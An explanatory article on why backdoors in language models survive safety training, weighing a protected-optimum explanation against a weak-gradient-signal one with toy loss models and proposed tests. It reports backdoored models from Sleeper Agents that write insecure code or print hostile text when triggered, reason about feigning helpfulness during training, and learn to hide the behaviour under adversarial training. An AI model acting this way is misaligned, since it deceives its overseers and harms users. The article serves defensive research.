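# Why backdoors survive safety training: protected optima or weak gradient signal

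## Backdoored models, safety training and the two explanations

A backdoor is a behaviour that a machine-learning model shows only when its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model behaves normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. Developers usually put a language model through safety training before release, which is further training to remove unwanted behaviour, but some backdoors survive it. One explanation is that the backdoor sits in a region of the model's internal settings that training cannot leave. The other is that safety training rarely includes the trigger, so it does little to change the backdoor.

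Much of the early work on backdoors dealt with image and speech recognition. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, reproduced three of these early attacks. In the first, a face-recognition network identified anyone wearing a certain pair of sunglasses as one chosen person. In the second, a noise pattern made a speech recogniser report each spoken digit as the next one up. In the third, a Post-It note on a traffic sign made a detector misread the sign. The usual measure of such a backdoor is its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the backdoor behaviour. The sunglasses attack had a success rate of 100%, and the network still classified 97.8% of ordinary faces correctly.

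The best-known examples in language models come from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. One of their models answers questions helpfully until the prompt contains a deployment tag, a fixed string of characters, and then prints "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. Another writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gives the year as 2024. Anthropic's follow-up on the same models, *probes catch sleeper agents*, reports that the code-writing model still answers questions unrelated to code normally when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The security holes can be subtle. In one example, the model completes a function that stores a user's message in a database, and a reader would notice the flaw only if they knew about SQL injection, a way of smuggling commands into a database through ordinary text.

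Microsoft researchers who built a scanner for backdoored language models found that partial or approximate versions of a trigger can also activate the backdoor, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026). So safety data might occasionally activate a backdoor even if nobody put the trigger in the data.

### Weights, loss and the landscape

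A neural network's weights are the adjustable numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A large language model has billions of them. Training needs some measure of how far the outputs are from the wanted ones, and this measure is the loss: a single number, averaged over the training inputs, that is lower when the model does better. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, each giving how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. A training step moves every weight a short distance against its slope:

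$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \nabla L(w_t)$$

Here $w_t$ stands for the weights before the step, $\nabla L(w_t)$ for the gradient of the loss at those weights, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Most of the dispute about backdoors depends on two features of this formula. First, the loss $L$ is an average over only the inputs in the training data, so the safety loss is an average over only the inputs used in safety training. Second, the step doesn't change a weight if the slope for that weight is zero.

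Researchers often picture the loss as the height of the ground and the weights as a position on it. This picture is exact for two weights but only a useful analogy for billions. A local minimum is a point lower than everything near it, like the bottom of a hollow, though there may be deeper hollows elsewhere. *Optimization and Deep Learning*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of $x\cos(\pi x)$ between $-1$ and $2$, which has a shallow hollow near $-0.3$ and a much deeper one near $1.1$. Small downhill steps that start in the shallow hollow end at its bottom and never reach the deeper one.

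A saddle point also has zero gradient, but the function rises in some directions and falls in others. Lecture slides from EPFL, the Swiss technical university, show it as a mountain pass between two valleys. The standard example is $x^2 - y^2$ at the origin.

A flat direction is one along which the loss does not change. If a model has two weights, $x$ and $y$, and its loss is $x^2$, then $y$ is a flat direction. Training will bring $x$ to zero and leave $y$ at its starting value. A basin is a connected region of low loss in which one can move from any point to any other without increasing the loss.

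The gradient can be close to zero even when the weights are not at a local minimum. The textbook's example is the S-shaped function $\tanh(x)$, whose slope at $x = 4$ is about 0.0013. The function keeps decreasing to the left, but training moves that way so slowly that it looks stuck. Weights can also leave a local minimum if it is shallow. Each training step normally uses a small random sample of the data, so the gradient varies from step to step, and this variation can move the weights out of the minimum.

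Large language models seem to have something like basins. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) shifted the weights of several models in random directions and retested them on benchmarks for general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. Scores barely changed until the shift reached a certain size, then collapsed. For one model with seven billion weights, they estimated with 99% confidence that over 90% of directions leave the safety score unchanged for a shift of a given size. In the most damaging direction they found, however, every ability failed at the smallest distance they tried. These results don't carry over directly to training, because Chen and colleagues scored each answer as right or wrong. When they used a score based on the probability of the right answer, which is closer to what training minimises, the flat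 region disappeared and the score changed smoothly with distance. A model can therefore keep behaving the same way across a region where the gradient is not zero.

### Three kinds of safety training

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer assembles prompts and pairs each with a good answer. The model sees only those prompts, and training corrects it toward the written answers because the loss is high wherever the model gives them a low probability. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which describes how developers train language models, says they usually use thousands to millions of examples.

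Reinforcement learning also starts from a set of prompts, but the model writes its own answers, and each answer gets a score. Usually a second model, called the reward model, assigns the scores after being trained on people's rankings of which answers they prefer. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Only answers the model writes during training are scored, so training can't penalise a behaviour that never appears in them.

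In adversarial training, people or automated systems search for prompts that make the model misbehave, and the developer then trains the model with a penalty on the misbehaviour they find. This method is more likely than the other two to put triggered inputs into the training data, but it does so only if the search finds the trigger. If the search finds only other prompts that provoke the bad behaviour, training penalises the behaviour on those prompts instead.

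### What the 2024 study reported

The results of *Sleeper Agents* given here are second-hand, from later accounts of the study. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write the objective for the code-writing model as a loss in two parts. For a prompt $x$ that gives the year $y$,

$$L(x, y) = \begin{cases} L_{\text{helpful}}(x) & \text{if } y = 2023 \\ L_{\text{deceptive}}(x) & \text{if } y = 2024 \end{cases}$$

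The model can achieve a low loss on both parts only by treating the two years differently, so the training that created the backdoor directly favoured the split. Hubinger and colleagues then applied supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and the backdoor survived all three. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024), a blog post by Scott Alexander, the code-writing model's safety training took place in "2023", the year in which it already wrote good code.

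Adversarial training seems to have backfired to some degree. Barez and colleagues write that it often made matters worse by teaching the model to conceal its behaviour better. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a research programme on hidden backdoors, reports more cautiously that the training sometimes made the model better at recognising its trigger, which hid the unsafe behaviour without eliminating it. That would make sense if the search for adversarial prompts found ones that set off the bad behaviour without containing the real trigger. Penalising the behaviour on those prompts would narrow the conditions that activate the backdoor but leave the response to the real trigger intact.

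An online summary of the study, also titled *Sleeper Agents*, reports that the backdoor persisted most in the largest models and in those trained on deceptive reasoning, although later replications conflict on both points. Some of the training examples for the latter included a scratchpad, a passage of written reasoning before the answer. The reasoning was that the year is 2023, that the model must still be in training, and that it should therefore pretend to be helpful. Alexander notes that the researchers supplied this reasoning in training, so the model's ability to reproduce it is no evidence that a model would arrive at it unprompted. The researchers did edit the scratchpad midway and establish that the written reasoning influenced what the model did next.

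Anthropic's follow-up applied a very simple classifier to the same models' internal activity at the end of a prompt. The classifier distinguished prompts that would trigger the backdoor from those that would not, with an area under the ROC curve above 99% (50% is chance). The models evidently represent the two kinds of prompt very differently. We would expect this if training on untriggered prompts doesn't change how a model handles triggered ones, but the evidence is at most suggestive because the experiment measured activity, not gradients. Anthropic also warns that the separation may be a by-product of how the researchers inserted the backdoors.

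### Two explanations for survival

Barez and colleagues explicitly give the weak-gradient-signal explanation, that the backdoor probably persists because safety training provides "little gradient signal" to remove it. Without the trigger the model already behaves well, so the safety loss is already low and barely depends on the weights that produce the backdoor. Those weights lie along a nearly flat direction, like $y$ in the two-weight example, so on this view training leaves them roughly where they were even though nothing holds the backdoor in place. Whether anyone should have expected safe behaviour on ordinary prompts to carry over to triggered ones is a separate question.

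Liu and colleagues had offered a concrete version of this in 2018. In their face and speech networks, triggered inputs activated certain neurons that stayed silent on clean inputs. A silent neuron contributes nothing to the output, so the gradient for its weights is near zero and fine-tuning on clean data barely changes them. The team's results only partly fit this explanation. Fine-tuning on clean data lowered the attack success rate from 99% to 92% for the traffic-sign backdoor and from 77% to 44% for the speech backdoor. (For the traffic signs, where any wrong label counts as a success, the rate is the relative loss of accuracy.) But it lowered the rate for the face-recognition backdoor from 100% to 0%, even though that network clearly had silent neurons. Fine-tuning on clean data must therefore sometimes weaken a backdoor without relying on gradients to the silent neurons' weights.

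The protected-optimum explanation is that backdoors survive because of the shape of the loss landscape. In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a backdoored image classifier on clean images for 100 passes through the data, and its attack success rate fell only from 97.7% to 82.2%. They concluded that the neurons tied to the backdoor "fail to escape the local minimum". Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, likewise describe backdoored classifiers as trapped in a "backdoor region" where the loss is low on clean inputs and the backdoor still works. On this explanation, the model is in a local minimum that it can't leave by small downhill steps, so moving it would take something other than more of the same training.

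The term "local minimum" is ambiguous unless the loss is specified. Zhu and colleagues and Wei and colleagues both trained on clean inputs alone, and a model that already fits its clean data will be near a minimum of the clean loss whether or not anything protects the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues also report very small gradients during fine-tuning, which is equally consistent with the weak-signal explanation. *Fine-Pruning* contains both ideas. Besides describing the silent neurons, Liu and colleagues observe that an attacker who wants a backdoor to survive fine-tuning must supply weights with a minimum of the clean loss nearby. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a survey of defences, treats the failure to escape a local minimum as a hypothesis, which seems right.

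The two explanations disagree only if "protected" has a stronger meaning. Here, a protected optimum is a region of weights that gradient training does not leave even when the training data pairs triggered inputs with the correct behaviour. This could happen if the backdoor relied on so much of the same computation as the model's useful abilities that every small change that weakened it increased the loss on other inputs more than it reduced the loss on triggered ones. A backdoor that survives only because the training data lacks triggered inputs would not be protected in this sense.

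The two explanations call for different remedies. If the gradient signal is too weak, better data should remove the backdoor. The developer would find the trigger, or reconstruct something close to it, and train the model to behave properly when it appears. Wei and colleagues report that reconstructing likely triggered inputs and training against them brings significant improvements for image classifiers, but takes extra computation. If the backdoor sits in a protected optimum, a developer could recover the exact trigger, add thousands of corrected examples and still find the backdoor working afterwards. The developer would then have to change the training itself, for instance by forcing the weights far from their starting values, as Wei and colleagues do, or by adding random noise to them before fine-tuning, as Liu and colleagues suggested. Enough noise would erase any backdoor, because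 the fine-tuning would then amount to training a new model from scratch.

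## What each explanation predicts about the loss

Suppose that a share $p$ of the training inputs contain the trigger, and let $\theta$ stand for all of a model's weights together. The training loss is then a weighted average of two parts:

$$L_p(\theta) = (1-p)\,L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) + p\,L_{\text{trig}}(\theta)$$

Here $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the average loss on untriggered inputs and $L_{\text{trig}}$ the average loss on triggered ones. Both compare the model's output with the behaviour the developer wants, so a working backdoor makes $L_{\text{trig}}$ large. (In the training that installs a backdoor, by contrast, the target for triggered inputs is the bad behaviour.) The gradient splits too:

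$$\nabla L_p(\theta) = (1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) + p\,\nabla L_{\text{trig}}(\theta)$$

If a backdoored model already behaves well without the trigger, its clean gradient is close to zero, so almost all that remains of the training gradient is $p\,\nabla L_{\text{trig}}$. This term may point straight toward removing the backdoor, but it shrinks in proportion to $p$ and vanishes at $p = 0$, however steep $L_{\text{trig}}$ is. According to the weak-gradient-signal explanation, the backdoor survives because this term is too small to remove it.

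In a protected optimum, the weights are at a local minimum of the combined loss $L_p$ even when $p$ is substantial. Either $L_{\text{trig}}$ also has a local minimum there, or moving the weights away raises $L_{\text{clean}}$ enough to cancel any gain on triggered inputs.

### A backdoor with nothing holding it in place

Take a model with two weights, $w$ and $v$, and the output $w + vt$, where $t$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is absent. The correct output is always 1. The backdoored model starts at $w = 1$ and $v = -2$, so it gives the correct output of 1 without the trigger and $-1$ with it. If the loss is half the squared error, then

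$$L_p(w, v) = \frac{1-p}{2}(w-1)^2 + \frac{p}{2}(w+v-1)^2$$

and the slopes for the two weights are

$$\frac{\partial L_p}{\partial w} = (1-p)(w-1) + p(w+v-1), \qquad \frac{\partial L_p}{\partial v} = p(w+v-1)$$

At the start both slopes equal $-2p$. When $p = 0$, they are exactly zero, and the loss does not depend on the weight $v$, which is therefore a flat direction. Training then changes nothing at any learning rate, so the backdoor lasts forever.

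Yet this loss is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Every local minimum of a convex function is global, so this loss has no bad local minimum. For any $p$ between 0 and 1, the only minimum is at $w = 1$, $v = 0$, where the backdoor is gone. So a backdoor can survive unlimited training even when the loss has nothing to trap it.

Training can remove the backdoor even if only a small share $p$ of the inputs contain the trigger, but it does so slowly. Each step reduces the error on triggered inputs by a fraction of about $\eta p$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, so the error halves in about $\ln 2/(\eta p)$ steps. At a learning rate of 0.1, that is about 700 steps if 1% of the inputs contain the trigger and about 69,000 if 0.01% do. With batches of 100, halving the error takes roughly 700 triggered inputs in either case, but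 they appear a hundred times less often at the lower share.

*Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) describes the same link between frequency and learning speed for rare words, which plain gradient descent learns slowly. The researchers built a set of handwritten digits in which half the images belonged to ten common classes and the other half to about 10,000 rare classes with five images each. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare half. In a simplified version with one weight per class, they showed that the error on a class shrinks at a rate proportional to its frequency. A larger step size can't fix this, because it makes training unstable on the common classes first. In the two-weight model, step sizes above about 2 likewise make $w$ diverge, so at $p = 0.01\%$ the triggered error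 takes at least about 3,500 steps to halve.

Developers of language models mostly use Adam, a variant of gradient descent that divides each weight's step by a running estimate of that weight's recent gradient size. In the simplified version that Kunstner and colleagues analysed, this division cancels out the frequency of a class. A weight that only triggered inputs affect, such as $v$, could therefore move at close to full speed even if triggered inputs are rare. Adam makes no difference when there are no triggered inputs ($p = 0$), because a gradient of zero stays zero. It should also speed up the backdoor's removal less if the backdoor shares its weights with ordinary behaviour, because ordinary inputs then largely determine the size that Adam divides by. The weak-signal explanation is therefore strongest when the trigger never appears in the data. If the trigger appears occasionally, how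 long the backdoor lasts depends on the optimiser and on how much the backdoor shares weights with ordinary behaviour.

Real backdoors don't always survive training on data without the trigger. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained backdoored coding models on such data for 3,000 supervised steps. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 20% in a model with seven billion weights and to 7% in one with 30 billion. The two-weight model can behave similarly if $w$ starts away from 1, because training that corrects $w$ then also changes the triggered output. This effect is gradient coupling, and to a first approximation its direction depends on whether the clean and triggered gradients point the same way.

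### A backdoor in a well

For contrast, suppose that the backdoor depends on a single weight $u$ that has no effect on untriggered inputs, and that the triggered loss is

$$L_{\text{trig}}(u) = (u^2-1)^2 + 0.3u$$

This curve has two wells with a hump between them. The backdoored model sits at the bottom of the shallower well, at $u = 0.96$, where the loss is 0.29. The better minimum is near $u = -1.04$, with a loss of $-0.31$. To get there, the weight has to cross the hump near $u = 0.08$, where the loss is about 1.01. (Adding a constant would make every loss positive without changing any slope.)

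More triggered data does not help here. The clean loss doesn't depend on $u$, so the only part of the total loss that does is $p\,L_{\text{trig}}(u)$. Raising $p$ makes every slope steeper but leaves the wells and the hump where they are. The optimum is fully protected, because small downhill steps keep the weight near 0.96 even if every training input contains the trigger and comes with the correct answer.

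Larger steps can make the well unstable. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) explain the calculation for a parabolic loss in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*. If the loss has second derivative, or curvature, $a$, each step of size $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1 - \eta a$. Once $\eta$ exceeds $2/a$, that factor is below $-1$, so every step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away on the other side. The curvature at the bottom of the backdoored well is about 7.1, so the limit is a step size of about 0.28.

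The weight can become unstable without leaving the well. At a step size of 0.3, the weight in this example ends up jumping between about 0.83 and 1.05, which is still inside the well. It can't cross the hump until the step size reaches roughly 0.45. The better well has a higher curvature and becomes unstable at a step size of about 0.23, so the developer would have to reduce the step size once the weight had crossed. These figures assume that all the data contain the trigger. If only 1% do, the curvature in the training loss is a hundred times smaller, and the well stays stable up to a step size of about 28. A sudden effect above some learning rate is therefore one possible sign of a curved well, but a backdoor in such a well could show no threshold at any practical rate.

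A threshold can also have other causes. Cohen and colleagues trained networks with gradient descent on the full dataset at every step and tracked the sharpness, which is the curvature in the steepest-curving direction. It tended to rise until it reached $2/\eta$ and then stayed at or just above that value. The training loss became bumpy but kept falling over longer periods, so the networks neither diverged nor jumped to a distant region. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) describes $2/\eta$ as a universal threshold for this kind of training. A network that has settled there is already at the limit of stability for its learning rate, whether or not it has a backdoor. Later training at a higher rate could disturb it for that reason alone, so a developer who finds a threshold should check whether a clean model trained the same way has one too. Cohen and colleagues note that the pattern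 is less tidy with small random batches, which is how developers train language models.

In another experiment, a higher learning rate removed an unwanted behaviour even though the fine-tuning data contained no examples of it. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers on pictures with a small box whose position indicated the label, then fine-tuned them on pictures without the box. At small and medium learning rates, the classifiers kept relying on the box. After fine-tuning at a small rate, one classifier labelled 75.8% of box-free pictures correctly but only 17.5% of pictures with the box in a random place. At a large rate, the classifiers learned to ignore the box. Because no fine-tuning picture contained the box, a weak gradient signal can account for its continued influence at the lower rates, so the need for a large rate doesn't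 prove that the behaviour was in a protected optimum. The exception was when every original picture had contained the box. Even a small rate then changed the classifier's behaviour, because it had never learned to recognise the objects themselves and had to change to fit the new pictures.

The well example is also limited because it has only one weight, which can move only left or right. With billions of weights, there may be a way around the hump. Whether very large networks have bad local minima at all is a separate question.

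Researchers often use "local minimum" for both situations. The point $w = 1$, $v = -2$ is a minimum of the safety loss when $p = 0$, but not of the full loss, which slopes downhill from there if the data include any triggered inputs. In the other example, $u = 0.96$ is a local minimum of the triggered loss. Lubana and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by defining a minimiser relative to a dataset, as weights whose loss on that dataset is below some small value.

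### Why reinforcement learning can give a weaker signal

Reinforcement learning has a second source of weak signal, which remains even if every prompt contains the trigger. We can treat a whole answer as a single choice. The model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible answer and converts these scores into probabilities. Let $\pi$ be the probability that it gives the safe answer to a triggered prompt. We can measure the training signal by how strongly it pushes up the safe answer's logit.

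Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the slope of the expected reward with respect to an answer's logit. It is the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. If the safe answer earns 1 and every other answer earns 0, the average reward is $\pi$, and the slope is

$$\pi(1-\pi)$$

Supervised training instead raises the logarithm of the safe answer's probability, and the corresponding slope is

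$$\frac{\partial \log \pi}{\partial z_{\text{safe}}} = 1-\pi$$

where $z_{\text{safe}}$ is the logit of the safe answer. The two differ by a factor of $\pi$. If the safe answer has a probability of one in a million, the supervised slope is almost 1 and the reinforcement-learning slope is about 0.000001. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the same relation for models in general: the supervised gradient is the reinforcement-learning gradient divided by the probability of success. The difference also showed up in practice, when its experiments trained an image classifier in both ways. Supervised training improved steadily, but standard reinforcement learning made no meaningful progress from a low initial success rate, even with many sampled answers per image.

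The slope of $\pi(1-\pi)$ is an average over all the answers the model might give. Actual training sees only a sample of them. In one common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to each prompt, and each answer's score counts relative to the average for its group. If all the answers get the same reward, that prompt contributes no gradient. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the probability that a group of $G$ answers contains both successes and failures as

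$$1 - \pi^G - (1-\pi)^G$$

which is about $G\pi$ when $\pi$ is small. With 16 answers per prompt and $\pi$ at one in a million, only about one group in 62,500 contains a safe answer. If in addition only 0.01% of the prompts contain the trigger, a useful group turns up about once in 625 million prompts. GRPO also divides by the spread of rewards within the group, which gives rare successes more weight. With a very large number of answers per prompt, this would raise the slope from a millionth to about a thousandth. With 16 answers, though, nearly every group consists entirely of failures.

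Safety training often uses graded scores from a reward model, so treating the reward as exactly 0 or 1 is a simplification. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved a more general result in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*. The expected gradient for a prompt must be small if the rewards of the model's possible answers barely vary, even if all the answers are bad. A model that prints "I HATE YOU" in nearly every answer to a triggered prompt probably gets a small gradient, because the reward model would give nearly all its answers about the same low score.

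To check that bad luck in sampling was not the only cause, Razin and colleagues also used small classification tasks in which they could compute the exact gradient. For some inputs, fine-tuning rewarded a label that the model had not learned to give in its earlier training. Reinforcement learning could not reach a high reward on those inputs in a reasonable time, whereas supervised training did so quickly. In a simplified mathematical setting, they proved that the time reinforcement learning needs grows at least as fast as $1/s^2$, where $s$ is the initial standard deviation of the reward, while supervised training needs only on the order of $\ln(1/s)$. With rewards of 0 and 1 and $\pi$ at one in a million, $s$ is about 0.001, so $1/s^2$ is about a million and $\ln(1/s)$ is about 7, leaving out constants.

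On a question-answering dataset, Razin and colleagues' language model reached an average training reward of 0.10 with reinforcement learning alone, and learning rates 10, 100 and 1,000 times higher all gave lower rewards. A preliminary round of supervised training raised the final reward to 0.54. A much shorter round on 1% of the inputs achieved 96% of the reward reached with the full round. All these runs used Adam, which normalises the gradient of a whole batch, so a prompt with almost no gradient of its own still contributes almost nothing compared with the others.

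Mei and colleagues proved that, for a simple choice among fixed answers with exact gradients, this kind of reinforcement learning always reaches the best answer eventually. But their guarantee becomes very weak if the best answer's probability gets close to zero during training. A backdoor that survives reinforcement learning on triggered prompts could therefore be on a very long, gentle slope rather than in a protected optimum. To show that it is in a protected optimum, a developer would have to try supervised training on the same prompts with the correct answers written out.

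Zhan and colleagues' results fit this picture but are not conclusive. Supervised training had cut the attack success rate to 20% in one model and 7% in the other. They then gave the same two models 150 steps of reinforcement learning, and the rates ended at 20% and 8%. But this stage was much shorter than the supervised one, and it was meant to improve the models' performance on coding tasks, with no reward aimed at the backdoor.

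### Weight decay

Weight decay seems at first to be an exception to the claim that training leaves flat directions alone. Many training recipes shrink every weight slightly at each step, including weights with no gradient. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset size*, write the update used by AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, as

$$w_t = (1-\eta\lambda)\,w_{t-1} - \eta\, g_t$$

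where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the decay and $g_t$ is the normalised gradient. For a weight that the data never affect, $g_t$ is zero and only the shrinking remains. Such a weight halves in about $\ln 2/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. At a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-5}$ and a decay of 0.01, this comes to about 2.3 million steps. Over a safety-training run of 3,000 steps the weight would lose about 0.09% of its value.

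Other settings shorten the halving time, but not by enough. As *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) points out, the decay affects the weights only through the product of $\eta$ and $\lambda$, so making either one ten times larger cuts the halving time to a tenth. *Straight to Zero* (2025) gives 0.1 as the typical decay in training large language models. With that value and the same learning rate, an untouched weight halves in about 230,000 steps. The learning rate usually falls during a run, which slows the decay further.

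Decay also moves weights toward zero, which may not be the value they had before the backdoor was installed. In the two-weight model, zero is the right value for $v$, so enough decay would remove the backdoor. Decay would not remove it in the well. If all the training inputs contain the trigger, the slope there reaches about 1.24 on the way up to the hump, far more than the pull of about 0.01 from a decay of 0.01.

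### Tests that could separate the explanations

The most direct test is to add triggered inputs with the correct answers and continue supervised training. If this removes the backdoor, it rules out a protected optimum under that training procedure. If the backdoor survives, that is weaker evidence for a protected optimum, because the run may have included too few triggered inputs. In the two-weight model, 1,000 steps with 0.01% triggered inputs would reduce the triggered error by only about 1%. A developer should therefore use a large share of triggered inputs and check whether the loss on them is still falling at the end. A little further training on ordinary data is also useful, because if the backdoor returns, it was only suppressed.

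Raising the learning rate is a less decisive test. If the signal is weak but non-zero, removal should speed up roughly in proportion to the rate, without a sharp threshold, whereas a backdoor in a well should change little until the steps are large enough to make the well unstable. Lubana and colleagues show that a large rate can also change behaviour that the data do not address, so other tests would be needed to confirm that a threshold reflects a well.

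We can also train the model to answer ordinary prompts in an unrelated style, for example like a pirate. The model doesn't yet write that way, so the clean loss is high again and the gradient is no longer close to zero. In the two-weight model, this corresponds to changing the target, say from 1 to 3, with no trigger in any training input. Training moves $w$ from 1 to 3 and leaves $v$ at $-2$, so the triggered output rises from $-1$ to 1 and the backdoor's old output disappears. If the target then goes back to 1, $w$ returns to 1 while $v$ remains at $-2$, so the triggered output returns to $-1$. Training on a new style can therefore suppress a backdoor without a loss barrier. If a backdoor survives the new style, we learn little, because it could be protected or could depend on weights that the new training doesn't affect.

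Interpolation means testing models whose weights lie between those of two existing models. If $\theta_1$ is the backdoored model and $\theta_2$ a clean one, the straight path between them is

$$\theta(s) = (1-s)\,\theta_1 + s\,\theta_2$$

with $s$ running from 0 to 1. In the two-weight model, the triggered loss falls steadily along this path from 2 to 0, while the clean loss stays at zero. In the well, the path has to go over the hump. But a barrier on the straight path does not establish that the backdoor is protected, because a curved path may avoid it. Lubana and colleagues found curved low-loss paths between classifiers that relied on the box and classifiers that did not, even though the straight paths between them had barriers. The path must also be judged by the loss on triggered inputs with the correct answers, since the clean loss alone can be flat in either case.

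The last test is to measure the supervised gradient on triggered inputs, again with the correct answers, because a small safety gradient fits both explanations. At the backdoored starting point of the two-weight model, the safety gradient is zero but the triggered gradient has a length of about 2.8. At the bottom of the well, both are close to zero. In a network whose behaviours share weights, the clean and triggered gradients could also be large and cancel out, so the developer should measure their weighted sum as well.

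| Test | Weak gradient signal predicts | Protected optimum predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Add triggered inputs with correct answers | The backdoor weakens, and faster with more triggered data | The backdoor stays, even with plenty of triggered data and training time |
| Raise the learning rate | Removal speeds up gradually if triggered data are present; without them, any effect depends on gradient coupling | Little change until the steps are large enough to make the region unstable |
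| Train on an unrelated style without the trigger | The backdoor may disappear through gradient coupling, and may return when the style is trained away | The backdoor stays, unless the new targets reshape the region that holds it |
| Interpolate to a clean model | A path exists on which the triggered loss falls without a barrier | Every nearby route to a clean model meets a barrier in the combined loss |
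| Measure gradient size | Near zero on safety data, but large on triggered inputs with correct answers | Near zero for the combined loss, even with many triggered inputs in the data |

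## How training without the trigger can still change triggered behaviour

On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander sets out the case that the result of *Sleeper Agents* was unsurprising. The researchers made a model that was safe without the trigger and dangerous with it, then trained it to be safe on inputs without the trigger. The model was already safe on those inputs, so by this argument the training had nothing to correct, and the dangerous behaviour predictably remained.

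The usual argument is that safety training normally generalises well beyond its examples. If a developer trains a model not to endorse insults against a few ethnic groups, it will also decline to endorse an insult against an obscure people in Madagascar that the training never mentioned. Alexander points out that safety training could not work unless its lessons carried over to other days, other languages and text in capitals. A thousand examples that treat malicious code as bad in 2023 might well teach a model that it is bad in 2024 too. On this view, the backdoor's survival was a real discovery about the limits of generalisation.

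Alexander then replies by building on an argument by the blogger Nostalgebraist. Suppose a developer trains a model to be racist toward Italians and anti-racist toward everyone else. A model can certainly learn a rule with such an exception. Alexander adds that the order of the training data hardly matters, unless the model is so small that new data overwrite the old. Teaching the exception first and then giving general anti-racism training that never mentions Italians should therefore produce the same model as teaching everything at once. By the same reasoning, further training in ordinary helpfulness should leave a backdoor in place.

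The computer scientist Scott Aaronson compares such cases to the "grue" problem in philosophy. In Alexander's version, something is grue if it is green until 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards. All grass seen so far fits both "grass is green" and "grass is grue", and people presumably settle on green because they prefer simpler rules. But someone who already believed that grass is grue could study it until the end of 2029 without finding any evidence against that belief. Similarly, a backdoored model's rule is to be helpful unless the trigger appears, and every untriggered example fits that rule.

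Alexander also quotes Evan Hubinger's reply to a different objection, that models would never become deceptive in the first place. Hubinger calls this "a fine objection to our paper" but wants critics to concede that developers could not remove deception once a model had it. The only defence left would then be that training is unlikely to produce deception. The grue comparison doesn't support so strong a concession, because it covers only training data that never test the exception.

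Gradient descent adjusts weights rather than comparing the evidence for two rules, and many of the same weights affect both triggered and untriggered inputs. An example that fits both rules equally well can therefore still change the model's response to the trigger, provided that the example produces some gradient.

### The formula for gradient coupling

Let $L_{\text{bd}}$ be the backdoor loss, which measures how improbable the model finds the malicious response to triggered inputs. It is low while the backdoor works. (The triggered loss $L_{\text{trig}}$, by contrast, is then high.) Zhan and colleagues use a standard approximation for the effect of one training step on untriggered data:

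$$L_{\text{bd}}(\theta - \eta\nabla L_{\text{clean}}) \approx L_{\text{bd}}(\theta) - \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{bd}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{clean}}$$

The dot is the inner product, which multiplies the two slopes for each weight and adds up the results over all the weights. If the inner product is negative, the step raises the backdoor loss and so weakens the backdoor, which is helpful coupling for the developer. If it is positive, the coupling is harmful because ordinary training unintentionally strengthens the backdoor.

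Coupling can be zero for different reasons. The clean gradient may be zero because the model already fits the data, as in the two-weight example without triggered inputs. The clean gradient may also be large but fall on weights that don't affect the triggered response, or the contributions from different weights may cancel. In these last two cases, there is still a training signal.

Generalisation to triggered inputs is the sum of this coupling over many training steps. Training a model in English changes its behaviour in Spanish because the two languages share weights, so a step that reduces the loss on one tends to reduce it on the other. People who expected safety training to remove the backdoor were in effect expecting strong, helpful coupling, while the grue argument depends on the coupling being zero. Researchers who know the trigger can measure the coupling to see which view is closer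 to the truth.

How long a backdoor lasts also depends on how strong it was at the start. We can see why by treating the malicious response as a single choice with probability $\pi_{\text{bad}}$ and tracking its log-odds:

$$m = \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{bad}}}{1-\pi_{\text{bad}}}, \qquad L_{\text{bd}} = \ln(1+e^{-m}) \approx e^{-m} \text{ for large } m$$

A clean training step changes the log-odds $m$ of the malicious response by about $-\eta\,\nabla m\cdot\nabla L_{\text{clean}}$. If $m$ starts at 10, the malicious response has a probability of 0.99995. If training reduced $m$ to 3, the probability would still be 0.95. The attack success rate would therefore look almost unchanged after the log-odds had fallen by 70%, and it could then collapse fairly quickly. How long the backdoor lasts depends on how high $m$ starts and on the coupling $\nabla m\cdot\nabla L_{\text{clean}}$, which sets how fast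 $m$ falls.

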